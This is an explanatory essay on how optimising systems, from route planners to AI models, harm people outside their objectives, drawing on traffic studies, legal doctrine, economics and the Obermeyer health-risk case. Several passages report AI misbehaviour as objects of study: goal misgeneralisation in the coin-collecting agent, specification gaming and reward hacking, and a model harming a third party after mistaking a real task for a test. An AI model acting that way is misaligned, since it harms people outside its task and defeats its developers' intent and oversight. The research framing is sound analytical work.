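# Algorithmic transferred impact: testing whether an optimising system's side effects match its intended objectives

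## What is being tested and where the idea comes from

Algorithmic transferred impact is a working label for an optimising system's effect on people whose interests its objective does not include. The term has no settled use in the literature. An optimising system is a program that selects actions because they score well on some measure, whether it calculates the scores explicitly or has been trained to favour such actions. The route planner on a phone is the simplest example, and feed rankers, pricing programs and AI agents are others.

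Suppose the planner gives each driver the route with the shortest travel time. The motorway backs up at half past seven, a residential street beside it becomes four minutes faster, and the planner sends a few hundred cars an hour down the street. The drivers get to work sooner, but the residents, who do not use the planner, cannot get out of their driveways.

Navigation technology does sometimes send traffic on to residential streets. Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, screened 3,052 news articles and kept 90 that each reported a separate story of trouble caused by navigation technology, 50 of them from the UK. In 59 of the 90, the technology had moved traffic on to residential routes or shortcuts. In one story from New Jersey, a college student was late for class because through traffic had hemmed in a parked car. Press reports cannot show how common the problem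 is, though, because newspapers don't report on streets that became quieter. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from real navigation services. As more of the simulated drivers followed the recommendations, traffic converged on fewer roads, mostly highways and main arteries. In Florence, the share of carbon dioxide emitted on such roads rose from about 18% when no driver followed the recommendations to 36% when all of them did. Diversion on to residential streets is therefore probably not the typical case, and at high adoption the people living beside main roads may have the stronger complaint.

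### Three objectives, and the people outside them

"Objective" can mean three things here. The intended objective is what the people responsible wanted the system to achieve, such as less time lost in traffic. The specified objective is the measure written into the system, in this case each driver's predicted travel time. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation, describes current route calculation as based solely on saving the driver time. This is nearly accurate, although TomTom offers a profile that trades time against fuel. The realised objective is the goal that best explains what the system does in use, and it may differ from both of the others.

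AI safety researchers have made these distinctions for some years. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) takes the terms "ideal specification" (what the designer intended) and "design specification" (what the designer implemented) from Ortega and Maini (2018). *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds the system's actual behaviour as another level and calls what the designer implemented a proxy objective. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want.

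The realised objective of a hand-written shortest-path calculation is usually clear, but that of a trained system may not be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which sat in the same spot in every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned identical scores throughout training, so the researchers could not have worked out from the scores which goal the agent had learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the general form of this failure, known as goal misgeneralisation, in which a proxy goal rewards much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, and the system then behaves in new settings as if it were pursuing the proxy.

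An unintended stakeholder is anyone the system affects whose interests its objective leaves out, whether or not they use the system. The residents are also third parties, since they neither use the planner nor commissioned it. A driver can be an unintended stakeholder too, because the planner's objective includes her travel time but not the fumes outside her house. Two older concepts are similar. Value Sensitive Design, a method for bringing human values into engineering early, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who feel its impact without interacting with it (*Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*, 2026). In economics, externalities are costs or benefits that an activity imposes on third parties. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) applies this idea to optimisers,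 whose objective functions do not reflect such costs, and adds that an organisation's own people can bear them as well.

Under all of these definitions, every human on the planet is in theory an indirect stakeholder in something like a map service, an objection that *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) reports from within the Value Sensitive Design literature. Practitioners responded by restricting the term to people whom the technology "significantly" implicates, which leaves the researcher to decide who those are. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* suggests giving priority to outsiders who feel a strong effect and to large groups who feel a moderate one. That helps, but somebody still has to decide who counts. This is fairly easy for routing, where *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists local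 residents, parents, lorry drivers and local authorities as groups whose interests conflict with those of the app's users. It is much harder for a feed ranker with a billion users.

A side effect is an effect that is neither the system's goal nor a means to it. Sending cars down the residential street is a means, because the planner cannot save the four minutes without it. The blocked driveways and the noise are side effects, because they don't reduce anyone's travel time and the planner would choose the same street if every house on it were empty.

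### Three failures, two of them mismatches

The planner can go wrong if its specified objective differs from the intended one. Suppose the company wanted less delay across the whole city but told the planner to minimise each driver's own travel time. These objectives conflict when everyone's best route runs through the same bottleneck. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), by two Google engineers, reports that the leading navigation products all optimise individual trips and that none yet optimises the network. Over six months in ten US cities, Google Maps alternated by day between its usual algorithm and a version that steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city, using alternatives with similar travel times. The change altered the recommendations for under 2% of observed trips, and speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2%. The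 gain is small, but it shows that scoring trips one at a time had missed some city-wide benefit.

TomTom's eco-routing profile is perhaps a better example, because its environmental purpose is explicit. It weighs fuel against time separately for each trip. In the simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues, its benefit in Rome peaked when 70% of vehicles followed it and shrank beyond that, as the economical routes filled up. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave the name "specification gaming" to behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" when the goal a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy for the one they intended.

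The behaviour can also miss the specified objective. If the planner's data leave out the speed bumps and the school crossing, the planner may send drivers down the residential street when it is no faster for anybody, and so fail by its own measure. The coin-collecting agent is another example, if its reward really was for coins. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates this error from misspecification by assuming, for the sake of argument, that training fully achieves its objective, and asking what could still go wrong. It argues that an explicit mathematical function can never capture everything the developer wants, so some misspecification is inevitable. If this is right, an auditor who looks hard enough will always find a gap between the intended and the specified objective, so finding one proves little without knowing how large it is and whom it harms.

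Finally, a system can hurt outsiders even when the company specifies the objective it intended and the system achieves it. The company wanted to save its users time and specified that, and the planner does it, but the residents are still stuck. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) makes this point using requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. That field distinguishes between a bad description of the problem, a bad description of the solution and a bad program. The paper argues that a machine can impose externalities on its surroundings even when both descriptions and the program are complete and correct. One of its examples is Airbnb, which may treat its users without discrimination while changing the rents in the neighbourhoods where they stay.

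Only the first two failures are mismatches. When the system does what its makers specified and they specified what they wanted, comparing its behaviour with their intentions will show no mismatch. The objective itself may still be unacceptable, and a tester cannot determine that by examining the system alone.

The same traffic jam on the same street can be any of the three failures, depending on the state of the company's data and what the company wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early list of research problems in the field, places "avoiding side effects" among the problems caused by a wrong objective function and treats the whole list as a matter of accidents. That makes sense if the designer would have prevented the harm had anyone thought of it. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) doubts that this is usually true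 of online services. It proposes that, unless providers take on the costs themselves, we regard them as possibly unable or unwilling to deal with the externalities of their optimisation, or as lacking the incentive, rather than attributing the harm to poor design or accident. Together, the two positions mean that a company that never cared about the residents passes a mismatch test that a better-intentioned company would fail. Any such test has to deal with this problem, which is a large part of why establishing the intended objective takes real evidence.

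### The legal idea behind the name

The word "transferred" comes from criminal law. A shoots at B, meaning to kill him, but misses and kills C, a bystander. Anglo-American courts convict A of murdering C, on the theory that A's intent towards B transfers to C. Americans call this transferred intent, and the English usually call it transferred malice. In *Transferred Intent*, Husak (1996) thinks the first application may date from 1576, and quotes Matthew Hale's formula of 1736, that "the law transfers the malice to the party slain".

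Husak also reconstructs why people thought the doctrine was necessary. Murder is the intentional killing of a human being. If A tries to kill B but accidentally kills C instead, A has not intentionally killed anyone. Without a special rule, A is guilty of attempting to murder B and, probably, of the manslaughter of C, which most people think is too little.

Fault usually transfers only to harm of the same kind. In Husak's example, a man who aims at a duck and kills a person is not a murderer, because he never intended to kill a person. Stark (2023), in *Recycled Malice*, cites the Victorian case *R v Pembliton* and states the rule more technically, saying that fault can transfer only to harm covered by the same offence. Westen (2013), in *The Significance of Transferred Intent*, observes that people are also less convinced that A is responsible when C was not a reasonably foreseeable victim,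 or when the harm reached C by a different kind of threat from the one A unleashed.

Hardly anybody believes that an intention literally moves from one person to another, and the dispute is over whether this fiction is useful. Lord Mustill, a senior English judge, thought it gave rough justice and could stay "notwithstanding its lack of any sound intellectual basis". The critics Husak calls purists would drop it and convict A only of the attempt and the lesser homicide. Husak objects with the case of Arthur, who fires at two enemies and kills each with the bullet meant for the other. The purists' reasoning implies that Arthur murdered no one, which is hard to accept. Abolitionists think A is a murderer without any fiction, because he intended to kill a human being and did kill one. Husak replies that "intentionally killing a human being" may require that A killed a particular person on purpose,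 and that the wording doesn't settle whether it does. He proposes punishing A as severely as a murderer without pretending that he is one.

Tomlin (2022), in *Accidentally Killing on Purpose*, objects that a conviction describes what happened and to whom, as well as fixing a sentence. If the verdict is simply that A murdered C, it leaves out B, whom A tried to kill. Also convicting A of the attempt on B would include B, but it uses one intention twice, and Stark asks where that would stop. In his example, a man sets fire to a house to kill one neighbour, and three guests he knew nothing about die with her. If intent can be reused freely, he has committed four murders. Stark would abandon the doctrine. The critics seem to have the stronger theoretical argument, and even in Stark's account, the doctrine's main support is that its result in the simple bad-aim case seems right to most people.

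### Where the analogy fails

The law transfers A's wish to harm B to the bystander, but an optimiser usually has no B, and the route planner wished nobody harm. Software's lack of a mind is not the only obstacle. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) point out that the law has never treated intent as a plain report of someone's inner states, and that it routinely infers, imputes or even invents intent to serve its purposes. But even if we impute an intention to the planner, it is the innocent one of shortening a journey, and transferring that to the residents makes nobody guilty. Any blame for the effect on them must come from somewhere else, such as carelessness or a statutory duty. The same-kind limit would block the transfer anyway, since the planner aims to save minutes and the residents get noise and blocked driveways.

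The doctrine of transferred intent fits reasonably well when someone instructs an AI agent to knock a competitor's website offline and it also takes down a clinic's site on the same server. But most of the cases that worry regulators and researchers are closer to disparate impact, the part of discrimination law that deals with effects and doesn't require a motive.

Westen's observation about foreseeable victims in the legal debate also applies here, because a company that could have predicted the jam is in a different position from one that could not. Tomlin's complaint about the missing victim applies too, with the roles changed, because a company that judges its planner by its users' travel times leaves residents out of its record. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* noted in 2018 that Waze, a popular navigation app, had no explicit way of getting feedback from people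 who were affected by its routes but did not use the app.

The test has four steps. The first is to establish the objective in all three senses, and the second is to measure the effect on the people outside it. The third is to decide whether that effect was an aim, a means or a side effect. The fourth is to ask whether the objective required the effect, or whether a feasible version of the system would have served the objective about as well and done less harm.

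## Why optimisation harms people its objective leaves out

A route planner that scores routes only by travel time doesn't account for harm to residential streets, but that alone doesn't obviously lead it to ruin them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective does ruin what the objective leaves out.

### The omitted-attributes theorem

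In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and would always like more of each. Resources are finite, so once the world reaches its limits, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person gives a robot, which can stand for any AI system, an objective that counts only J of the L attributes (J < L). The robot changes the world step by step until its objective is as high as the limits allow.

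Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose the robot stopped with some omitted attribute still above its floor. It could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on a counted attribute. This would raise its score, so it had not reached a final state. The proof requires only that the omitted attribute uses up something a counted attribute could use, and the robot need not be hostile.

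The person might still end up better off if the counted attributes gain enough. The second theorem gives the conditions that rule this out, whichever attributes the person chose to count and however the robot optimises. The first condition is, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states worth at least that much must be compact.) This tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, or takes more resources to produce. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a minimum low enough that things become bad before the attribute reaches it. Given the first condition, for any level of utility, there is a minimum low enough that full optimisation ends below that level.

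Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two of the four the objective counted.

### A town with two attributes

A smaller case shows the order of events. Let x be drivers' time saved and y be residents' quiet, in units that make them equally valuable, so that the true value is x + y. Neither can be negative, and the road network allows only combinations where x² + y² ≤ 100. The town starts at (6, 6), which has a value of 12. Since 36 + 36 = 72, which is below the limit of 100, drivers can gain time without residents losing any quiet.

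Now a planner maximises x alone, giving up quiet only where this saves time. It first reaches (8, 6), worth 14. No slack is left at this point, because 64 + 36 = 100, so saving any more time reduces the residents' quiet. The loss also grows with each further unit of time saved. The ninth unit reduces quiet by 1.64 units, and the tenth removes the remaining 4.36.

| Stage | Time saved (x) | Quiet (y) | True value |
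|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Slack runs out | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| One unit further | 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| Back to the starting value | 9.74 | 2.26 | 12 |
| Best state for x alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Anyone who measured the planner's effects during the first stretch would have seen only improvement, and even a survey of the residents would have found nothing wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even if a proxy correlates positively with the real target in some reference data, maximising the proxy may not maximise the target, so the proxy needs to be validated under the optimisation pressure it will meet in use. Data from a year when few drivers used the planner are therefore weak evidence about a year when most of them do.

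The outcome also depends on the floor. Suppose a by-law keeps quiet at 4 or above. The planner still drives it down to the floor, as the first theorem predicts, but the town ends at about (9.17, 4), worth 13.17, which is better than where it started. Judged by total value, this is not a problem, even though the residents have lost a third of their quiet.

The original model cannot represent this complaint, because all its attributes belong to one person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Someone who gives up quiet in return for time may have made a good trade. But when drivers get the time and residents lose the quiet, a higher total doesn't compensate the residents. For people the objective leaves out, the first theorem is therefore probably more important than the second, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it "not surprising".

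### What would prevent it

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute fixed, in which case a gain on its objective can be a real gain. The planner would then stop at (8, 6). But somebody has to know what the omitted attributes are, and there may be a great many. Researchers working on impact measures have tried to avoid this problem by penalising change to the world in general.

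The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. This fails if the robot can waste resources, because it might destroy a lot of quiet to save a trivial amount of time. The only safe policy then is to switch it off at once. If the robot never wastes anything, the person can guarantee some improvement by always including in the objective the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use. At (8, 6) that attribute is quiet, so the objective should switch from time to quiet, and the town moves towards its best point at about (7.07, 7.07), which has a value of 14.14. For this to work, the robot must change the world slowly compared with how often the person revises the objective, and it must not obstruct the revisions.

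Revision also depends on the reviser noticing the residents, which a company that hears only from its users may never do.

### How far the theorem reaches

Several of the model's assumptions fail in real systems, sometimes to the outsiders' benefit.

In the model, every omitted attribute competes with every counted one, but many real interests don't compete with the objective. A shorter route can save fuel as well as time, so an objective that ignores the people living along it can still reduce the exhaust they breathe. If navigation services draw traffic on to main roads, as they did in the simulations of three Italian cities, some side streets presumably get quieter. Optimisation should not harm an interest that shares no scarce resource with the objective, and it should help one that benefits from the same changes.

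The model also assumes that the robot optimises completely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most known cases of reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Under the conditions they study, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends towards catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this and produces valuable outcomes. In the two-attribute town, the right limit would stop the planner near (8, 6). This is somewhat reassuring about existing software, but if a planner is harmless only because its capability is limited, residents have reason to worry about a more capable version.

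Real systems also don't always pursue one fixed objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes how developers train general-purpose AI in stages, each with its own objective and with rules that keep the system close to the result of the previous stage. The theorem doesn't cover this mix of objectives and rules, but that doesn't show that such systems are safe. The paper treats the partly conflicting objectives as a further obstacle to guarantees.

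A more basic limitation is that the theorem covers only objectives that leave an attribute out altogether, while an objective could include every attribute and still be too simple. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) attributes this criticism to the philosopher Sven Neth. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks more generally when maximising a proxy does harm, and thinks the answer poses a problem for applying decision theory.

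Cross and colleagues took up that case and found that an objective can count every attribute and still lead to a state people value very little. For any such state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, there is some objective that increases with every attribute and leads there. Their example is a restaurant agent that has learned to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on how it trades one against the other, it may serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction completely.

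The harm depends on how wrong the weights are. In the two-attribute town, a planner that counts quiet at a tenth of its true value ends near (9.95, 1.00), worth 10.9, hardly better than ignoring quiet. At half its true value, the result is (8.94, 4.47), worth 13.4. At nine-tenths, the town finishes within 0.02 of the best possible total. Kulynych and colleagues derive a similar pattern for a class of strictly concave utility functions, where the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the provider's estimate of social benefit, so small errors do little harm. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that disastrous objectives exist and cannot say how likely training is to produce one. Including the outsiders at roughly the right weight removes most of the damage in problems shaped like the town, but it may not in problems with awkward limits.

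Much of this literature refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates cases that people often confuse. The proxy may stay informative while the real goal reaches its maximum. In the weak form of the law, the goal stays below its maximum however far the proxy rises. In the strong form, the goal falls. The planner reaches the strong form only after (8, 6). Showing that an objective omits someone is therefore a reason to check for harm, but does not establish it.

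### How modelling choices leave people out

The theorem assumes the omission, while *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) explains how omissions arise. Anyone who sets up an optimisation must choose which decisions it covers, what its objective is and which constraints apply, and each choice can leave people out.

Harm can begin with how a system's decisions are defined. A planner that picks a driving route for one trip cannot suggest taking the bus, and it may treat the five-hundredth car down a street like the first. Laufer and colleagues warn about making interdependent decisions separately, as when a transport authority fixes its car-pool lanes and then sets its tolls without considering them. The same problem can arise when a decision is repeated. Predictive policing software sent officers to places where the records showed crime, and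 later studies explained how such predictions can reinforce themselves.

An objective tends to reflect the interests of the people who set it. In one of the paper's examples, a company board without union representatives decides to spend earnings on dividends, while a board that included them might spend more on wages. People outside the organisation are in an even weaker position. Those living downstream of a factory, for example, may not know that anyone is making a decision that affects them. The choice of measure can also exclude people the designers meant to include, as happened when a health-risk score used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care.

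Constraints limit the harm to outsiders, but they give no reason to prefer one permitted option to another, and the best-scoring option often only just meets the constraint. A developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will tend to build that number and no more. The by-law in the two-attribute town worked the same way, and the residents got exactly 4. Laufer and colleagues compare a city that lets private companies maximise profit, provided they serve poor neighbourhoods, with a city whose transport agency maximises access within a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and money, yet they could provide very different levels of service.

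A designer can leave people out of an objective carelessly or deliberately. For example, a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The omission was careless if the designer didn't know about the conditions, and deliberate if they did. The optimisation problem is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which it was by reading the problem. Calling the switch "optimal" doesn't justify it, because any decision is optimal given a suitable objective and a narrow enough set of options.

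Nokhiz and colleagues divide the causes differently, into ignorance, error and a preference for immediate gains. Their example of ignorance is a company that gives its employees staggered time slots at the water cooler to cut waiting. The employees lose the informal conversations that build trust and spread ideas. They may also gain a bit more privacy, which nobody planned.

These categories are useful for a company that wants to do better, but they do not obviously cover one that understood the harm and went ahead. Nokhiz and colleagues also concede that different people may classify the same case differently, and that their method may miss some affected groups. The distinction between careless and deliberate omission seems more useful for assigning blame, though it is harder to apply.

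### Externalities, and tools for the people who bear them

Economists had a theory of externalities long before feed-ranking algorithms existed. A factory pays for its coal and labour but not for the damage its smoke does to its neighbours' laundry, so its costs are lower than the cost to society, and it produces too much smoke.

In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity in line with the harm it does. In the two-attribute town, suppose the planner's operator pays one unit for each unit of quiet lost. At (8, 6), the tax on the next bit of time saved would be a third more than that time is worth, so the planner goes no further. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could bargain instead if property rights are clear and bargaining costs are low. Bargaining is unlikely to work here, because the residents would have to negotiate with several hundred strangers an hour over the use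 of a public road.

Nokhiz and colleagues apply the Pigouvian idea inside the optimiser. They add weighted harms to outsiders to the cost that the system minimises, and subtract weighted benefits. Somebody must still choose the weights, and they don't claim that their framework can settle whether an hour saved on road construction justifies displacing a household. Another difficulty seems to be that an objective can include people's interests but value them as someone else would. Their revised water-cooler schedule, for example, adds a term for the costs and benefits of conversation between each pair of employees, but the benefits they discuss are mainly the company's, such as new ideas. The figures may be adjusted later using reports of employee satisfaction.

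All of this depends on the provider, or on someone who can compel it. Kulynych and colleagues begin with a provider that sincerely wants to maximise social benefit as well as its own gain, but has to work from an estimate of that benefit. They define the externality as the difference in social benefit between the system it builds and the one it would have built with a correct estimate. A provider that knows only about its users will leave everyone else out of the estimate, as in the Airbnb example. A provider that gains by pushing its costs on to others will probably do more damage.

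They therefore propose protective optimisation technologies, tools that let affected people change a system's behaviour from outside, without its provider's cooperation. Users of these tools change the system's inputs so that it causes less harm while still pursuing its own objective. For example, Uber drivers have switched off the app at the same time to make it raise fares.

Their main case is Leonia, a New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York City. As Waze sent more commuters through it, the town briefly closed its streets to outside traffic, which turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues looked for a subtler method. They modelled the streets as a network of 251 junctions and 661 road segments, and assumed that Waze would send drivers through town whenever that was faster than the highway. They then used an algorithm to search for the cheapest set of segments on which to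 slow traffic, with measures such as speed bumps or stop signs, so that every route through town took at least as long as the highway.

With no changes to Leonia's streets, the model sent traffic through the town once the highway slowed to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could add up to 25% to the time needed to cross a road segment, traffic stayed out until the highway slowed to 26 miles per hour. With up to 75%, it stayed out until 19. In Lieusaint, a larger French town, the 75% option lowered the threshold from 16 miles per hour to below 10. These results come from a model that relies on a guess about Waze's routing rule. Speed bumps can't keep traffic out once the highway comes to a standstill, however many the town installs, and they also make residents' own trips longer.

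Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that if several groups deploy such tools against each other, those with the most money and expertise will probably win, and they are seldom the people who most need protection. They add that even if Leonia succeeded, the cars would probably go through another town.

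## Establishing what the system was meant to do

The cars outside Leonia residents' houses didn't by themselves show that Waze had failed at anything. A tester can't tell whether a system has departed from its objective without first defining that objective, and everyone involved has a reason to define it after seeing the result.

A company facing complaints can describe its aim narrowly, as saving its users time, so that nothing that happens to the residents counts as a failure. It can also describe the aim so loosely ("better journeys") that no evidence could contradict it. Critics can misstate the aim too, by treating an advertising slogan about better cities as an engineering requirement. The best protection against this is evidence that dates from before anyone knew about the harm and states the aim specifically enough that the system could have failed to meet it. If the company described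 its aim differently on different occasions, the tester should record every version.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table lists the main kinds of evidence, starting with those that are hardest to fit to a convenient story afterwards.

| Evidence | What it proves best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function, ranking weights or prediction target | The specified objective | Why anyone chose it, and what a trained system learned from it |
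| Launch criteria | Which results would have stopped a release | Aims that nobody measured |
| Internal goals and plans | What the team that wrote them wanted | Whether the people who approved the launch agreed |
| Instructions to the model | What a developer or user asked for in one case | Whatever they took for granted |
| Published behaviour specification | What the developer told the public it was aiming for | Whether training pursued it |
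| Marketing claims | What customers had reason to expect | Whether anyone built the system to do it |

The reward function is the first evidence to consider because the system ran on it, but it is weak evidence of what the designers intended. For example, a feed ranker's formula might give a comment thirty times the weight of a like. Its designers may have wanted more conversation between friends or more time in front of advertisements, and the same formula could serve either aim.

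Launch criteria are often overlooked as evidence of what a system was meant to do. Suppose the planner's developers will release an update only if it cuts users' travel time by 1% and doesn't increase crashes, and they set no limit on residential traffic. They would then release an update that met both conditions however much traffic it sent down residential streets. This doesn't prove that they wanted the extra traffic, or even knew of it, but it does show that protecting residents from it was not a condition of release. What developers measure can also count against a narrow description of their aims. The Google engineers who tried steering Maps users away from congested roads measured speeds on those roads, so they could hardly claim later that they weren't concerned with delay across the network.

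A company's internal goals are the closest evidence of what it intended, and juries have seen documents that record such goals. But a large company has many intentions, and a growth team's target may contradict a policy team's memo from the same month. The tester then has to find out which one the people who approved the launch were using.

Instructions to an AI model are easy to read but incomplete. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space won't usually add that it should leave a colleague's files alone, because any competent assistant would know that. A tester who relies only on the literal wording will therefore miss part of what the user wanted.

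### Published behaviour specifications

Some AI developers now write down intentions they would otherwise leave unstated. OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls the document a "public description of how we want our models to behave". When the first version came out, Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed it as some basis for telling ChatGPT's intended behaviours from side effects. Each version is dated, so a tester can use the one that applied when the model acted.

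The revision of 29 October 2026 groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The intended objective therefore covers people other than the user, whereas a planner that scores only travel time leaves the residents out of its objective. A model that foreseeably harmed outsiders could depart from the Spec even if its user was satisfied.

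However, this protection depends partly on the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from "root" level, which only the Spec itself can set, to user level, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz relays an assessment by Claude Opus, an AI model, that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Because users can override the rule, their instructions are part of a tester's evidence. If the user told the model not to worry about side effects, careless harm to a third party may no longer breach that rule, although it may still breach one of the Spec's firmer limits. Another rule, which is at root level, requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. A model that harmed someone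 because it took the situation for a test would thus have departed from what OpenAI intended.

The revision also combined two risks that the Spec had listed separately, misaligned goals and execution errors, into one category of failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them apart, and a tester has good reason to agree, because a model with the wrong goal will probably cause the same harm again, while one that made an execution error may not. Both versions list harmful instructions, which the earlier one (OpenAI, 2025) described as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm.

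A gap between OpenAI's Model Spec and a model's behaviour is decent evidence that the model departed from what OpenAI wanted, but poor evidence that OpenAI was hiding anything. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of current behaviour. It explains that OpenAI's models don't fully match the Spec because training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, and can never cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

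The Spec is weaker evidence about how OpenAI trains its models. In it, OpenAI commits to optimising responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. Readers would need the reward functions or the launch criteria to confirm that this is the specified objective. OpenAI has released test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible, but those test how the models behave, not what OpenAI optimises them for.

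### A score that met its specification

American healthcare provides a well-documented case of a specified objective that differed from the intended one. Health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to score patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred anyone above the 55th percentile to their doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them.

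The researchers had the patients' scores, later costs and medical records, so they could check whether patients with the same score had similar costs and were equally ill. Costs were similar at the median score, where Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

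The racial disparity arose because the software predicted the cost of care. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity in health between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

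Obermeyer and colleagues then tried changing the predicted quantity. They trained one model on the hospital's data to predict total cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The 46.5% figure came from a simulation that removed the health gap entirely, which none of the new models did. The researchers also worked with the software's manufacturer on national data covering about 3.7 million insured patients. There, a target that combined health with cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

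*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The national data partly address this limitation, though they come from the same product.

The hospital used the scores to decide whom to help, so "predicting cost" does not adequately describe what the system was meant to do. The manufacturer could truthfully have said that its product predicts cost well, and testers have to watch for convenient descriptions like this. The usual quality checks would not have caught the problem, because they compare a model's predictions with the quantity it predicts. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which returns to this case, shows that when a model predicts a proxy, giving it more information can make it better at predicting the proxy but worse at predicting the real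 outcome.

### Whose objective counts

The manufacturer and the hospital each had their own objective, and most AI systems involve more parties and more objectives. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, separates them by dividing a machine-learning system into five layers, at each of which identifiable people make deliberate choices. The last column of the table applies the layers to the health-risk score.

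| Layer | Who acts there | In the health-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective function | Investor, developer | The manufacturer chose to predict cost |
| Training | Developer | It trained the model on insurance data |
| Deployment | Provider, deployer | The hospital used the scores to fill its programme |
| User | End user | Doctors considered the patients referred to them |
| Later oversight | User, operator | Someone could have compared the scores with patients' health |

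Hilbert grades responsibility by how specific each party's intention was. The manufacturer of a die with only one face knows what it will show. The manufacturer of an ordinary die chose the odds but not the result of each roll, and is responsible for the risks it knew or should have known those odds carried. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, and its developer is in the same position as the manufacturer of the ordinary die.

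Hilbert concludes from this that "the chain is never broken; it is only more or less attenuated". Every kind of machine learning needs an objective before learning can start, and people always choose that objective, as well as the data, the deployment and the use. If another model generates the reward signal, the chain gets longer, but somebody set up that model too. Hilbert allows one exception, a system that rewrites its own objective function and ends up with goals that don't derive from any human input, but says no such system exists.

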